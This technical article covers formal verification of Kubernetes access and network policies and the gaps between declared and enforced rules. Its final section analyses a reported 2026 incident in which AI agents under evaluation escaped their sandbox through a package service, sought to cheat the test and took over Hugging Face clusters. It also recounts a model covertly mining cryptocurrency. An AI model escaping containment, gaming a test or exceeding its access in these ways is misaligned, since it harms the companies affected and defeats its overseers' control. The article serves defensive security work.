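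One case involved the descheduler, an optional controller that evicts badly placed pods. The scheduler was set to prefer certain nodes and, if possible, to spread pods evenly, while the descheduler required an even spread. Each setting was reasonable on its own, but together they caused an endless cycle. The descheduler evicted pods, the Deployment controller replaced them, and the scheduler put the replacements back in places that violated the descheduler's requirement.

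Kivi starts with the smallest possible cluster and adds nodes and pods until it finds a violation or reaches a limit. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Liu and colleagues tested eight cases based on real failures, and each failure appeared with no more than three nodes and six pods. They doubled the largest values to set the limit at six nodes of each type and six pods per node. Most checks finished within 100 seconds, and all finished within 25 minutes. Without the small-cluster approach, checks ran for more than 10,000 seconds on clusters of 50 nodes or fewer. They also found two faults in the descheduler.

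The limit comes from the same eight cases used to evaluate Kivi, so the results are weak evidence that Kivi would catch other failures. A model with one type of node stops at 36 pods, so it would miss a fault that appears only when a namespace exceeds 100 pods. In the previous section's container example, by contrast, a short proof showed that two containers were enough.

Kivi does not model role bindings or network policies, but its results still matter for access because the scheduler decides which workloads share a node. The approach could also extend to access rules, though an administrator would first have to show that adding tenants or pods could not create a new kind of violation.

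### Proving that a controller reaches its goal

Kivi checks a model of each controller, which may differ from the real program. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves properties of the controller code itself. Developers write a controller in Rust along with a proof, and a tool called Verus checks the proof with an SMT solver.

The main property is eventually stable reconciliation:

∀d □[□desire(d) → ◇□match(d)]

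The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". If users stop changing the desired state d, the cluster must eventually match d and then keep matching it. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, whereas an invariant is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens.

Sun and colleagues describe a controller that checks whether a network service exists and, if it doesn't, creates the service and then a configuration object. If the controller crashes between creating the two, it finds the service when it restarts and never creates the configuration object. A test would reveal this bug only if it caused a crash between those two steps.

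The proofs allow any number of crashes and other faults, as long as the faults eventually stop. They cover controllers for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit, three widely used infrastructure programs. Each controller needed 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code. That is a lot of work for a controller that changes every month, but it may be worthwhile for one the whole cluster depends on.

Eventual correctness is a weak guarantee for access control. A controller that restores a deleted network policy after an hour satisfies it, even if the sandboxes could reach the internet in the meantime. Such a controller also needs a safety proof, which Anvil supports. The researchers used Anvil to prove that their RabbitMQ controller never performs an unsafe scaling operation. Neither kind of proof limits the permissions of the controller's service account.

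Other work addresses the same bugs by testing controllers or changing how they run. Before Anvil, *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presented Sieve, which disturbs a controller's view of the cluster and looks for unexpected results. Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. *Garen* (2026) analyses 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and finds many still unresolved, partly because the Kubernetes project often rejected fixes that would break compatibility or reduce performance. It proposes making each round of a controller's work atomic, so that all of its changes take effect or none do. Sun (2025) extended the Anvil work in a dissertation, and according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, Anvil's developers are now building and verifying controllers that come with Kubernetes.

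### Checking audit logs against a specification

A company can also check its cluster's behavior against a formal model. In *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking*, Silaş and Crăciun describe a tool they built to replay a cluster's audit log through a TLA+ specification. The tool explores far fewer states than ordinary model checking does, because the log already gives the order of events.

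The API server sends each audit event to the tool, which keeps those that concern tenants. The relevant fields include the user and groups, the verb, the resource, the namespace and whether the request succeeded. From these, the tool updates its record of namespaces, roles and bindings, then checks five properties:

- No binding gives one tenant's group access to another tenant's namespace.
- No group successfully uses another tenant's namespace, unless its members are cluster administrators.
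- No binding refers to something that no longer exists.
- No RoleBinding uses the `cluster-admin` role.
- No tenant's group has a ClusterRoleBinding.

When the replay reaches a forbidden step, the tool accepts it because it actually happened, and raises an alert if the step caused a new violation. A normal TLA+ specification would not allow the step, so the replay would stop there. The tool saves the final state of each batch as the starting point for the next.

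Silaş and Crăciun ran five scenarios on a cluster of three virtual machines, each with a deliberate violation, and the tool detected them all. In one, a binding in tenant B's namespace mistakenly named tenant A's group. When a member of tenant A listed the pods there, the tool reported the event's audit ID, which an administrator could use to find the full record. These tests show that the alerts work end to end, but they don't measure how often real clusters break the rules.

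The tool also kept up with moderate activity. In the largest tests, with 1,000 actions, it finished between 7% and 12% later than the script that generated them. Processing took about 26 milliseconds per event with five tenants and 70 with ten. With ten tenants, it could therefore handle about 14 relevant events a second, so a busy cluster with many tenants might produce events faster than the tool can process them.

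A log can't show that an invariant always holds, because it records only one path through the possible states. Suppose someone extended the tool to cover network policies, as the researchers plan to do, and used it to monitor the script that replaces the sandboxes' policy. If the gap between policies lasts two seconds and a sandbox starts at random every five minutes on average, there is a 51% chance (e^(−200/300)) that the log will show no violations after 100 replacements, even though the script is unsafe. A model checker would find the fault before anyone ran the script.

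Checking the log can also miss a violation that the specification does not describe. If a sandbox uses the Ray job service to read the storage key, the audit record names `ray-runner`, which has permission to read it. The request breaks none of the five properties. To detect the violation, the tool would need the identity of whoever submitted the Ray job, which the API server never receives.

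## Where enforced policy departs from declared policy

Every check so far assumes that the cluster does what its objects specify. If P is the declared policy and E is the enforced policy, that assumption fails dangerously for any request or connection x that satisfies:

E(x) ∧ ¬P(x)

When E(x) ∧ ¬P(x) holds, the cluster permits something that the policy forbids. The opposite mismatch, P(x) ∧ ¬E(x), usually breaks somebody's job, so people tend to notice it. A solver cannot find either mismatch from the Kubernetes objects alone, because E also depends on network plugins, node settings, cloud accounts and the container runtime.

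### Enforcement that is missing or late

A NetworkPolicy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it, and some plugins do so only after an administrator turns enforcement on. AWS's *Amazon VPC CNI now supports Kubernetes NetworkPolicy enforcement* (2023) announced the feature for Amazon's own plugin, where it was off by default. An administrator therefore has to check the plugin's settings as well as which plugin the cluster uses.

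A plugin may also support network policies only partially. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* explains that the plugin ignores IPv4 rules in an IPv6 cluster and does not enforce policies on Windows nodes or on standalone pods, which no controller owns. In the invented GPU cluster, `notebook` starts experiments by creating pods directly, so this plugin would not enforce any network policy on them. A Job owns Ana's trainers, but the same page limits enforcement to pods in a Deployment, so her company should test whether the plugin covers them.

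Rules can also reach a node late. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a pod may start unprotected if the plugin has not finished processing a new policy, and the API does not show when it finishes. Once a plugin has processed a policy, it is supposed to isolate each new pod from the moment the pod starts. But Amazon's plugin, in its standard mode, sets up the rules while the pod is starting and allows all traffic until they are ready, according to AWS's *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies*. Code in a sandbox could contact the internet during that time.

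The plugin also has a strict mode, in which pods start with all traffic denied unless they use the host network. According to AWS re:Post, deleting a pod's policies in this mode left the pod open to all traffic before version 1.19.3. Kubernetes leaves a pod open by default when no policy selects it, but an administrator who chose strict mode would expect its traffic to be denied.

Admission checks can be missing too. The API server calls webhooks over the network, and each webhook has a failure policy for when it does not answer. `Fail` rejects the request, and `Ignore` lets it through. Let Upₖ mean that webhook k answers in time, and Ignoreₖ that its failure policy is `Ignore`. A matching request gets past the webhook if this formula is true:

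Passₖ(r, o′) = [Upₖ ∧ Vₖ(r, o′)] ∨ [¬Upₖ ∧ Ignoreₖ]

A checker should leave Upₖ, the variable for whether webhook k is available, unknown. If the only rule against privileged pods is in a webhook set to `Ignore`, the solver will set Upₖ to false and return a privileged pod as a counterexample. Administrators may choose `Ignore` because with `Fail` an outage can block every new pod, including those needed to restore the webhook. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy mostly avoids this dilemma because it runs inside the API server.

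Policies stored as objects are also absent while a new cluster starts, or while administrators restore an existing cluster from a backup. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793* addresses this with file-based policies. The API server loads them before it handles requests and does not start if any are invalid. According to the Kubernetes project, they keep working when etcd is down. But they cannot refer to objects in the cluster, so a file-based policy cannot read its list of exempt namespaces from a ConfigMap.

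### Actions that bypass the enforcer

Admission control applies only to requests that pass through the API server. The kubelet can start static pods without it, from files on the node or from a web address. The kubelet normally registers a copy of each static pod with the API server so that administrators can see it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, if the pod fails admission, the kubelet still runs it but does not register the copy. A list of pods from the API would then omit the running pod. The effective control on static pods is write access to the location where the kubelet looks for these files.

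Direct requests to the kubelet's API, the container runtime's socket on each node, and etcd also bypass admission. Kubernetes' audit log does not record those sent to the kubelet or etcd, so a tool that replays the log would miss them. Few clusters have any authorization inside etcd, so anyone with an etcd client certificate, even one meant for health checks, can often read and change everything stored there.

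The kubelet does not necessarily check requests against RBAC. According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*, it accepts anonymous requests and allows every request by default. Most Kubernetes providers change these settings, but a company that builds its own nodes has to check them.

Kubernetes does not enforce a new policy on objects that already exist. If a company bans privileged pods on Tuesday, a privileged training pod that started on Monday keeps running, perhaps for weeks. If that pod then fails, the Job controller cannot replace it, because the API server rejects the new pod. Administrators should look for existing violations before they enforce the policy, so that they can find unsafe pods and avoid interrupting jobs.

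Host-network pods can also bypass declared policy, though less obviously. Most network plugins treat a host-network pod's traffic as coming from its node, and a pod must accept connections from its own node. With these plugins, a host-network pod can reach Ana's checkpoint store whenever the scheduler puts both on the same node, even if the store's inbound policy forbids it. A checker can model this by adding each node to the reachability matrix as a sender and assuming that any host-network pod may run there. Red Hat advises recording such pods as known exceptions.

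### GPU traffic outside the pod network

Large training jobs exchange data between machines by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory directly. This bypasses the operating system's kernel, which saves processor time, according to OKD, the community version of OpenShift. Most CNI plugins enforce network policy in the kernel, so they do not apply it to RDMA transfers.

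RDMA traffic often uses separate network cards, which creates another gap. Amazon's plugin applies policies only to a pod's primary interface. On some of Google's GPU machines, a pod that uses RDMA must take all of the node's secondary network cards, according to Google Cloud's *Create a custom AI-optimized GKE cluster which uses A4 or A3 Ultra*. This keeps two pods on one node from sharing a card, but the cards still connect to other nodes.

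RDMA can carry sensitive data. Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, list gradients, model weights, datasets and checkpoints among the data it carries. Their main example is the cache an inference server builds from a user's prompt. The cache travels unencrypted when one server passes it to another over RDMA, because RDMA bypasses the kernel's encryption.

NVIDIA offers a way to run one of Google's GPU networking systems without the host network, so network policies still apply to the pod's ordinary interface. The policies may not filter the GPU interfaces, so administrators should test those separately.

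A checker can represent the extra routes by adding them to the direct connections. Let On(p, f) mean that pod p has an interface on RDMA network f:

Conn′(p, q) = Conn(p, q) ∨ ∃f [On(p, f) ∧ On(q, f)]

The formula leaves out ports for simplicity. Under the formula, everything on one RDMA network can communicate. This is the cautious assumption unless the switches divide the network into isolated parts, in which case each part becomes a separate f. The facts about On come from device assignments and switch settings, since no NetworkPolicy contains them.

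### Authority from outside the cluster

Some permissions, including those for blob storage, come from the cloud provider. On Google's managed Kubernetes service, a role in the customer's cloud account can authorize a request to the API server that no RBAC binding permits.

Pods can also get cloud permissions from the metadata service. AWS warns that a network policy may break pods that use their node's credentials, and that administrators may need to allow those pods to reach the service. An administrator who allows this for a whole namespace gives every pod there the node's cloud role. Pods with their own cloud roles do not need the metadata service, so administrators can block it for them.

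One more rule adds this route to the combined calculation of permissions and connections:

```
cloud_role(P, R) :- reaches(P, metadata, C), runs_on(P, N), node_role(N, R).
```

A pod can use its node's cloud role if it can reach the metadata service. The cluster's objects show which node each pod runs on (`runs_on`), but each node's role (`node_role`) and the permissions behind it have to come from the cloud provider.

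### Rules that mean something different

Researchers showed in early 2026 that read access to `nodes/proxy` also permits running commands, according to the Kubernetes project. A checker that classifies permissions by their verb would have marked this permission as harmless. Administrators should replace it with the narrower kubelet permissions.

A network policy that denies all traffic is only guaranteed to block TCP, UDP and SCTP. Network plugins may differ in whether they block other protocols, such as ICMP, which `ping` uses. A solver's proof that a pod can send nothing therefore covers only those three protocols.

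Two objects can share a name and behave differently. AWS's documentation for its own ClusterNetworkPolicy lists a default denial as the last step of evaluation, but the Kubernetes project's object of the same name allows traffic that matches no rule. The AWS page also states that pods have no restrictions by default, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. A translator should test unmatched traffic on a live cluster before choosing either meaning.

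### Flaws in the software underneath

The code that isolates a container can fail even if every setting is right. NVIDIA's container toolkit needs high privileges on the node to add GPU devices and driver files to a container at startup. The toolkit had other serious flaws before the race condition that NVIDIA disclosed in July 2026. CVE-2024-0132 could let a specially made container image reach the node's file system, and CVE-2025-23266 could let an attacker run code with elevated permissions.

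Declared policy does not change when someone exploits such a flaw. Ana's pod still passes the Baseline standard and its service account still has no permissions, but its code may now control the node. Kyverno's flaws raised the same problem for a policy engine, and a similar pessimistic rule can measure the damage:

```
acts_as(P, A) :- gpu(P), runs_on(P, N), runs_on(Q, N), account(Q, A).
```

This rule assumes that any GPU pod can take over its node and use the service account of every other pod there. If the calculation shows that a trainer could control the cluster, administrators can move the pods that use the powerful account to nodes that run no GPU workloads. They should also record the toolkit version on each node, because patching the toolkit removes a known flaw without changing any access rule.

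### Measuring declared and observed ports

Bufalino and colleagues measured part of the gap in 287 Kubernetes applications. They installed each application from its Helm chart in an empty test cluster and compared the ports the chart declared with those the application opened. They ran each application twice to find ports that changed at every start. They also compared labels across applications, because two applications that work separately may conflict in the same cluster.

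They found 634 misconfigurations in 259 applications:

| Misconfiguration | Count | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No active network policies | 241 | Any pod can connect |
| Open port missing from the files | 188 | Policies based on the files overlook the port |
| Declared port that the application does not open | 67 | Another program in the pod can receive traffic meant for it |
| Conflicting labels | 57 | A Service can send requests to the wrong pods |
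| Port number that changes at each start | 35 | A policy must allow or block a wide range |
| Service with a wrong port | 35 | Requests fail or reach an unexpected program |
| Host network | 11 | Network policies may have no effect |

The undeclared ports included control channels for Concourse, a tool that builds and tests software. Only Concourse's main server should be able to use these channels, but they were open to every pod in the cluster, and the researchers could use them to run containers on Concourse's worker machines.

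The charts came from six organizations. Bitnami and Banzai Cloud publish charts for others to reuse, and all 209 of theirs had at least one problem. So did 32 of the 35 production charts from the Prometheus community and the CNCF. Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency maintain charts mainly for themselves, and only 18 of their 46 were affected. These groups add up to 290 charts, three more than the paper's total. The paper's table gives an average of 2.3 problems per chart for Bitnami and Banzai Cloud, 3.1 for the Prometheus community and the CNCF, and 0.7 for Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency. The paper's text gives higher averages.

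The total of 634 overstates how much cluster behavior differs from the files, because it includes charts without network policies. These charts are permissive, but the cluster enforces exactly what they declare. The clearest mismatches are the 290 ports that are undeclared, unopened or changing, though some of these are deliberate. Wikimedia, for example, declares only the ports that other components need and generates its network policies from that list, so its undeclared ports stay private.

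With network policies turned on, the paper lists problem ports that remained reachable in only 18 of the 101 charts with policies, even though it concludes that policies failed to fix the misconfigurations in most cases. Those 18 charts left 67 pods exposed. Changing port numbers were involved in only 12 of those pods, so most of the exposure had other causes. In some charts, strict policies selected host-network pods and had no effect.

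Existing security tools missed most of these discrepancies. None of the 11 that the researchers tried detected undeclared ports. Several examine running clusters, but they read the configuration from the API server and don't check which ports the containers have open.

### Testing plugins with generated policies

Bufalino and colleagues tested applications. To test the network plugins, Kubernetes developers built a suite that creates policies and checks their effect on live pods. Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* describes the method, which uses three namespaces with three pods in each:

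1. Every pod tries to connect to every pod, including itself, to confirm that all 81 connections work without policies.
2. The test creates, edits or deletes a policy, or changes the labels on a pod or namespace.
3. The pods try all 81 connections again.
4. The test compares the results with the expected matrix and reports any difference.

In one test of OVN-Kubernetes, a plugin used by OpenShift, all 81 connections should have succeeded, but the plugin blocked all 27 that started in one namespace. An earlier policy had changed the plugin's internal state, and the fault remained after the test deleted every policy. Checking the stored objects could not have revealed the fault, because no policies were left. The developers have since fixed the bug.

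The suite covers only about 30 common scenarios, and people had to work out the expected results. Cyclonus, a tool by Matt Fenwick, generates policies automatically by combining features such as direction, port, protocol and selector. A separate program, called the test oracle, implements the Kubernetes specification and calculates which connections each policy should allow. Cyclonus then probes the pods and compares the results with the oracle's.

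Cyclonus, a tool that tests whether network plugins enforce Kubernetes network policies correctly, found problems in almost every plugin its developers tried. One published run had 112 test cases. By the time of the developers' 2021 report, Antrea and Calico had fixed all the problems found in their plugins. Cilium passed most cases but did not fully support some features, including certain rules that identify pods by address range. Cyclonus still runs daily against Antrea and Cilium, though active development has moved to the Kubernetes project's network policy repository.

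The run tested static rules far more thoroughly than changes. It had 51 cases tagged for outbound rules but only one that changed a pod's labels and one that deleted a policy. It also waited 15 seconds after each change before probing. The wait avoids false failures while a plugin applies the change, but the test would miss a pod that was unprotected for its first five seconds.

An oracle can also be wrong. In an example that Cyclonus scored as fully correct, the expected result shows a pod unable to connect to itself, which no NetworkPolicy should be able to cause. If a plugin and the oracle implement the specification incorrectly in the same way, the test will pass.

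### Measuring the gap in one cluster

A company can combine these methods to test its own cluster. It needs three comparisons, because permissions, connections and configuration can each be wrong while the others look correct.

A SubjectAccessReview request to the API server names a user, groups and an action. The server returns the authorizers' decision without performing the action. A test can query every combination of the values that appear in the roles, plus an invented value to represent everything else. With 200 identities, 60 resource types, eight verbs and 30 namespaces, this takes 2.88 million queries, or about an hour and a half at 500 per second. If the results disagree with the predicted permissions, there may be another authorizer, such as the cloud provider's.

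These queries don't run admission checks, but the company can test those by submitting sample pods as dry runs, which pass through admission but are never stored. The samples should include the counterexamples that a solver returned for earlier versions of the policy. Queries to the API server also don't show whether a kubelet allows every request, so the company has to check each kubelet's settings.

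Test pods that probe the predicted connections should have the same namespaces and labels as the real workloads, and run on several nodes in case one has outdated rules. Probing should begin as soon as each pod starts, and the GPU interfaces need separate tests. The tests also need a control, a connection that ought to work, so that a dead server isn't mistaken for a successful block. Because the test pods share the workloads' labels, a Service may start sending them real requests. Keeping them marked as unready usually prevents this.

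A cluster's stored configuration can drift from the reviewed configuration when someone makes an urgent change by hand or when an object never reaches the cluster. Red Hat warns that a Helm template can omit a NetworkPolicy without reporting an error if it misreads the setting that enables the policy. A comparison should therefore start from the files a reviewer approved and check the cluster for objects that are missing, changed or unexpected.

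Comparing the declared and enforced versions of a policy as text will turn up many harmless differences, because the API server fills in defaults and admission services edit objects. A solver can check whether the two versions are equivalent and report only the differences that affect access.

Some drift happens outside the stored objects. Each API server loads its own copy of the file-based admission policies, so if the copies differ, the same request may succeed on one server and fail on another. Kubernetes publishes a hash of each server's files in its metrics, which makes such differences easy to detect. Network plugins are harder to inspect. AWS re:Post describes a cluster where the NetworkPolicy was correct, but Amazon's plugin never received any rules because Kyverno interfered with an intermediate object the plugin needed. AWS also recommends replacing every node after removing a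 network policy plugin, since old rules may remain on the node with no corresponding object.

Even a careful set of probes tests only a small fraction of the connections a solver can check. A cluster with 1,000 pods has about 131 billion combinations of sender, receiver, port number and protocol, counting only TCP and UDP. Testing them all at 10,000 probes a second would take five months, and the policies would change long before then. If the company tests 10,000 combinations at random and every result matches, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all combinations are wrong, but that could still be 39 million. Choosing one case for each rule, node and interface should find more faults than choosing at random, but it gives no statistical bound.

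A failed connection also doesn't prove that a policy blocked it. With UDP, the lack of a reply may mean that a policy blocked the packet or that the program did not respond. About 8% of Bufalino and colleagues' initial findings were false reports of open UDP ports, which they had to remove. If a cloud firewall blocks the connection, the probe fails as expected even when the NetworkPolicy has no effect. To confirm that the plugin enforces the policy, the company can repeat the probe with and without the policy between two test pods that no firewall separates.

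## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of policy verification

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into production clusters at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Accounts of the intrusion identify several access settings that helped the models get in or go further. We can turn each setting into a property to check, then work out which checks would have failed before the incident and which would have passed.

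### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The containers installed software through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package service that could fetch files from outside.

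On 8 July, models running as agents began using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test and suspected that Hugging Face held useful material. On 11 July they ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's dataset workers, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access in more than one cluster. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part.

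Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own evaluation. A week later, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 actions, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*.

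The two companies describe the extent of the access differently:

| | OpenAI's report | Hugging Face's timeline, as trackr.live summarizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Code ran on 41 dataset workers, with root access on at least one node | The agents' pods spread across eleven nodes |
| Clusters | Administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another | Cluster-admin on two clusters |

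The machine counts may not conflict, because several workers can share a node. The cluster counts are harder to reconcile. OpenAI describes the administrator-equivalent access as a read-only inventory, but elsewhere in its report it refers to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. The summary comes from *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a commentary trackr.live published in August.

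### The properties that would have failed

| Setting | Property | Data a checker needs | Result before the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sandboxes could reach a package service with internet access | No sandbox can reach the internet, directly or through a relay | Network rules for the sandboxes and the service, and a list of relays | Passes for direct connections; fails if the service can forward anywhere |
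| Pods at Hugging Face could obtain their node's credentials | No ordinary pod can act as its node | Network policies, the plugin's behavior and the cloud provider's metadata settings | Fails |
| A storage driver's role let it create pods in every namespace | No dataset worker can gain the power to create pods across the cluster | Roles, bindings, gain rules and the accounts on each node | Fails |
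| No admission rule blocked privileged pods | Only approved system components can run privileged pods | Admission policies, their bindings and exemptions | Fails |
| A credential with `system:masters` rights worked in several clusters | No secret in one cluster gives administrator access to another | The identity, groups and clusters behind each stored credential | Fails if the checker has this data; otherwise passes wrongly |

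These properties were easy enough to identify before July. The Baseline standard already prohibited privileged pods, and the Kubernetes documentation already listed pod creation as a way to gain permissions. *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had described the danger from node credentials.

### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's report does not say whether the sandboxes ran on Kubernetes, but the relay calculation works for any network with known rules. On 9 July, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls stopped it, so a proof that the sandboxes had no direct route to the internet would have been correct, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

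A relay check would have caught this only if it pessimistically assumed that an intruder could take over Artifactory and use every connection open to it. Under that assumption, the check would still have flagged a problem after OpenAI's first repair. Agents had reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, using a different flaw. In early July, after they overloaded the service, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. Agents reached the internet again about two days after the rebuilt service started. The repair had closed known flaws but left the connections from the sandboxes to Artifactory and from Artifactory to the internet in place.

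*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls this bad design because every agent could reach a shared component that had network access. The description is fair, but package mirrors are so common that a team might well have recorded the failed check as an accepted exception. OpenAI had already received stronger warnings than a solver could provide. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to reach other systems, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

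*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an earlier, simpler form of the problem, which researchers at Alibaba met while training ROME, an AI agent. A cloud firewall reported a burst of policy violations from their training servers. The researchers traced the activity to the model, which had opened a tunnel to an outside address and used training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, though no prompt had asked for either. The tunnel connected directly, without a relay such as Artifactory. If the declared rules permitted that connection, an ordinary egress check would have flagged it, but if they forbade it, the researchers would have needed live probes to discover that the rules were not being enforced. Access rules could not have identified the mining, because the model was allowed to use the GPUs, but a strict egress allowlist could have kept it from contacting a mining network.

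### Node credentials and the storage driver

The node credentials at Hugging Face gave limited access by themselves. OpenAI reports that one agent used them to read information about its node and pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for secrets and broader lists. A checker that examined only the node's direct permissions would have predicted this and might have rated the exposure as minor.

The storage driver made the intrusion much more serious. Storage drivers usually run on every node, so an intruder who controls any node can often use the driver's service account. According to trackr.live, the driver's ClusterRole let it create pods throughout the cluster. A fixed-point calculation starting from a dataset worker would add the node's permissions, then the driver's, and then those of every service account a new pod could use.

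A scanner that lists accounts with cluster-wide pod creation would have flagged the driver's role, so Hugging Face did not need a solver to find it. The agents also looked for the role themselves. According to OpenAI's chronology, they examined the driver's source code and RBAC configuration on 11 July, 50 minutes before they first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker.

A scanner could have reported the role and the node credentials as separate findings without showing that together they gave a dataset worker control of the cluster. That worker processed files from strangers, so the combination was more urgent than either finding alone.

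### The missing admission rule

Delinea notes that Hugging Face named the missing admission policy as one of its own mistakes. The obvious fix is to enforce Baseline everywhere except in the namespaces of system components that need more access. Storage drivers often mount directories from the node, which Baseline forbids, so the driver's namespace would probably have been exempt.

That repair would not have been enough. The driver's account could create pods in every namespace, including the exempt one. A check of who can use the exemption gives these results:

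| Repair | Where the driver's account could still create a privileged pod |
|---|---|
| None | In any namespace |
| Enforce Baseline, with the driver's namespace exempt | In the driver's namespace |
| Remove pod creation from the driver's role | Nowhere directly |
| Both | Nowhere directly, and Baseline also stops accounts that have no access to the exempt namespace |

Formal verification would have been more useful here than in finding the original fault. An administrator can see that a cluster has no rule against privileged pods, but can much more easily overlook that a new rule exempts the one namespace an intruder needs.

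Even with both repairs, intruders may be able to use a privileged pod that is already running. OpenAI writes that one agent obtained root access to a production node by entering "a privileged workload", but does not say whether the agents had created that workload. Admission rules about a pod's settings do not stop someone from running commands in a pod that the cluster has already accepted. The checker therefore needs to verify a second property: no dataset worker can gain permission to run commands in an exempt pod, whether through the API server or the kubelet.

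Hugging Face added stricter admission controls after the intrusion. Its first disclosure does not describe the new rules, so an outsider cannot run this check on them.

### One credential for several clusters

The shared credential belonged to a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. According to OpenAI, an agent used a compromised worker's service account to read the secret that held the credential, and the tool then listed about 54 clusters as destinations. trackr.live reports that the credential carried `system:masters` rights, which RBAC cannot restrict. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying of the tool, "we had wrongly provisioned that broker".

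This may have been the most damaging of the settings, because it did not depend on the storage driver. If the dataset worker's own account could read the secret, fixing the driver's role and blocking every privileged pod would not have protected the other clusters. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the account was the worker's own or another on the same machine.

A checker that analyzes one cluster at a time would miss the connection. In the first cluster, it would see an account with permission to read a secret. In the second, it would see an administrator. Nothing in either cluster's role bindings shows that the secret contains the administrator's credential. To connect them, an analyst could add this rule:

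```
acts_as(P, I, B) :- can_read(P, S, A), credential(S, I, B).
```

If pod P can read secret S in cluster A, and S contains a credential for identity I in cluster B, then P can act as I in cluster B. Effective permissions supply `can_read`, but `credential` has to come from an inventory, because Kubernetes does not interpret the contents of an ordinary secret. If the inventory is incomplete, the proof will pass when it should fail.

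The layout of the secrets added to the damage. One production secret held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. RBAC can limit an account to one secret but not to one key inside it, so an account that needed a single key would get all 136. A tool that measures excess privilege by counting RBAC permissions would report no excess, because the account needs to read the secret. Splitting the secret by application would let the role bindings show which applications' keys each account can read.

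### Flaws and permitted actions that the checks would miss

Analyzing access rules could not have revealed the unknown flaws in Artifactory or in Hugging Face's dataset software. OpenAI's agents found several in Artifactory alone, so patching each one as it appeared was a poor basis for containment. A checker can instead assume that the software will fail. If Hugging Face had assumed that any dataset worker might run hostile code, a checker would have shown that the properties did not hold for its clusters, even if nobody knew which flaw would let the code in.

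Known flaws are easier to include. On 19 July, agents used a published Linux kernel flaw to get from an Artifactory container to its node in a managed Kubernetes cluster, and then gained cluster-admin on that cluster. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a conference talk in which OpenAI blamed service accounts with too many permissions and described agents taking cloud credentials from the metadata service. These weaknesses closely resemble those at Hugging Face. OpenAI says this episode did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, but the same checks could have shown how much control an intruder would gain from one node.

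Policy verification also cannot detect the misuse of valid credentials. On 10 July, agents found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, all with write access. The policy permits a request made with one of those tokens because it looks like a request from the token's owner. CNCF TAG Security warns about this kind of exposure, in which an access token is left in a public repository. Shorter token lifetimes and secret scanning can reduce the danger, but a proof about what each user may do still assumes that only the user has the token.

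OpenAI found that agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. A rule that approved images by registry and name could have passed verification and would still have accepted the substitute. Requiring the original image's digest would have blocked it. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute.

Egress rules at Hugging Face would have had a similar problem. The agents exchanged data with compromised workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, which dataset workers have an obvious reason to contact. An allowlist containing only that site would still have permitted the traffic, because only the site's own permissions could limit which repositories the workers used.

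### OpenAI's changes to its research environment

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected environment to run in a small virtual machine and initially denied these workloads all outbound access. It blocked Artifactory and later removed it from the environment. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened and tested its research systems.

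The technical report describes a longer-term design. OpenAI had used egress allowlists since at least 2024, but the new rules also cover indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links. They prohibit high-risk workloads from having any direct or transitive internet access. Because this rule covers transitive access, it is the same property that the relay check tests, and a far better target for verification than a ban on direct connections alone.

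As an exception, high-risk workloads may use a cached internet service for specific tasks, and OpenAI might let other workloads use the same service to fetch live pages. If one server handles both uses, high-risk workloads can reach a server that has internet access, and the pessimistic relay check fails just as it would have for Artifactory. OpenAI could avoid this by giving high-risk workloads a separate, read-only copy of the cache. The report does not specify which arrangement OpenAI uses.

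High-risk workloads also get two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Let S(x) and C(x) mean that the sandbox layer and the cluster layer permit connection x. Traffic can leave only if both do:

Leave(x) = S(x) ∧ C(x)

A checker could prove that Leave(x) is false for every forbidden connection even if a single layer blocked all of them. It should therefore run twice, first with S(x) set to true everywhere and then with C(x) set to true everywhere. If both runs pass, either layer can fail completely without allowing a forbidden connection.

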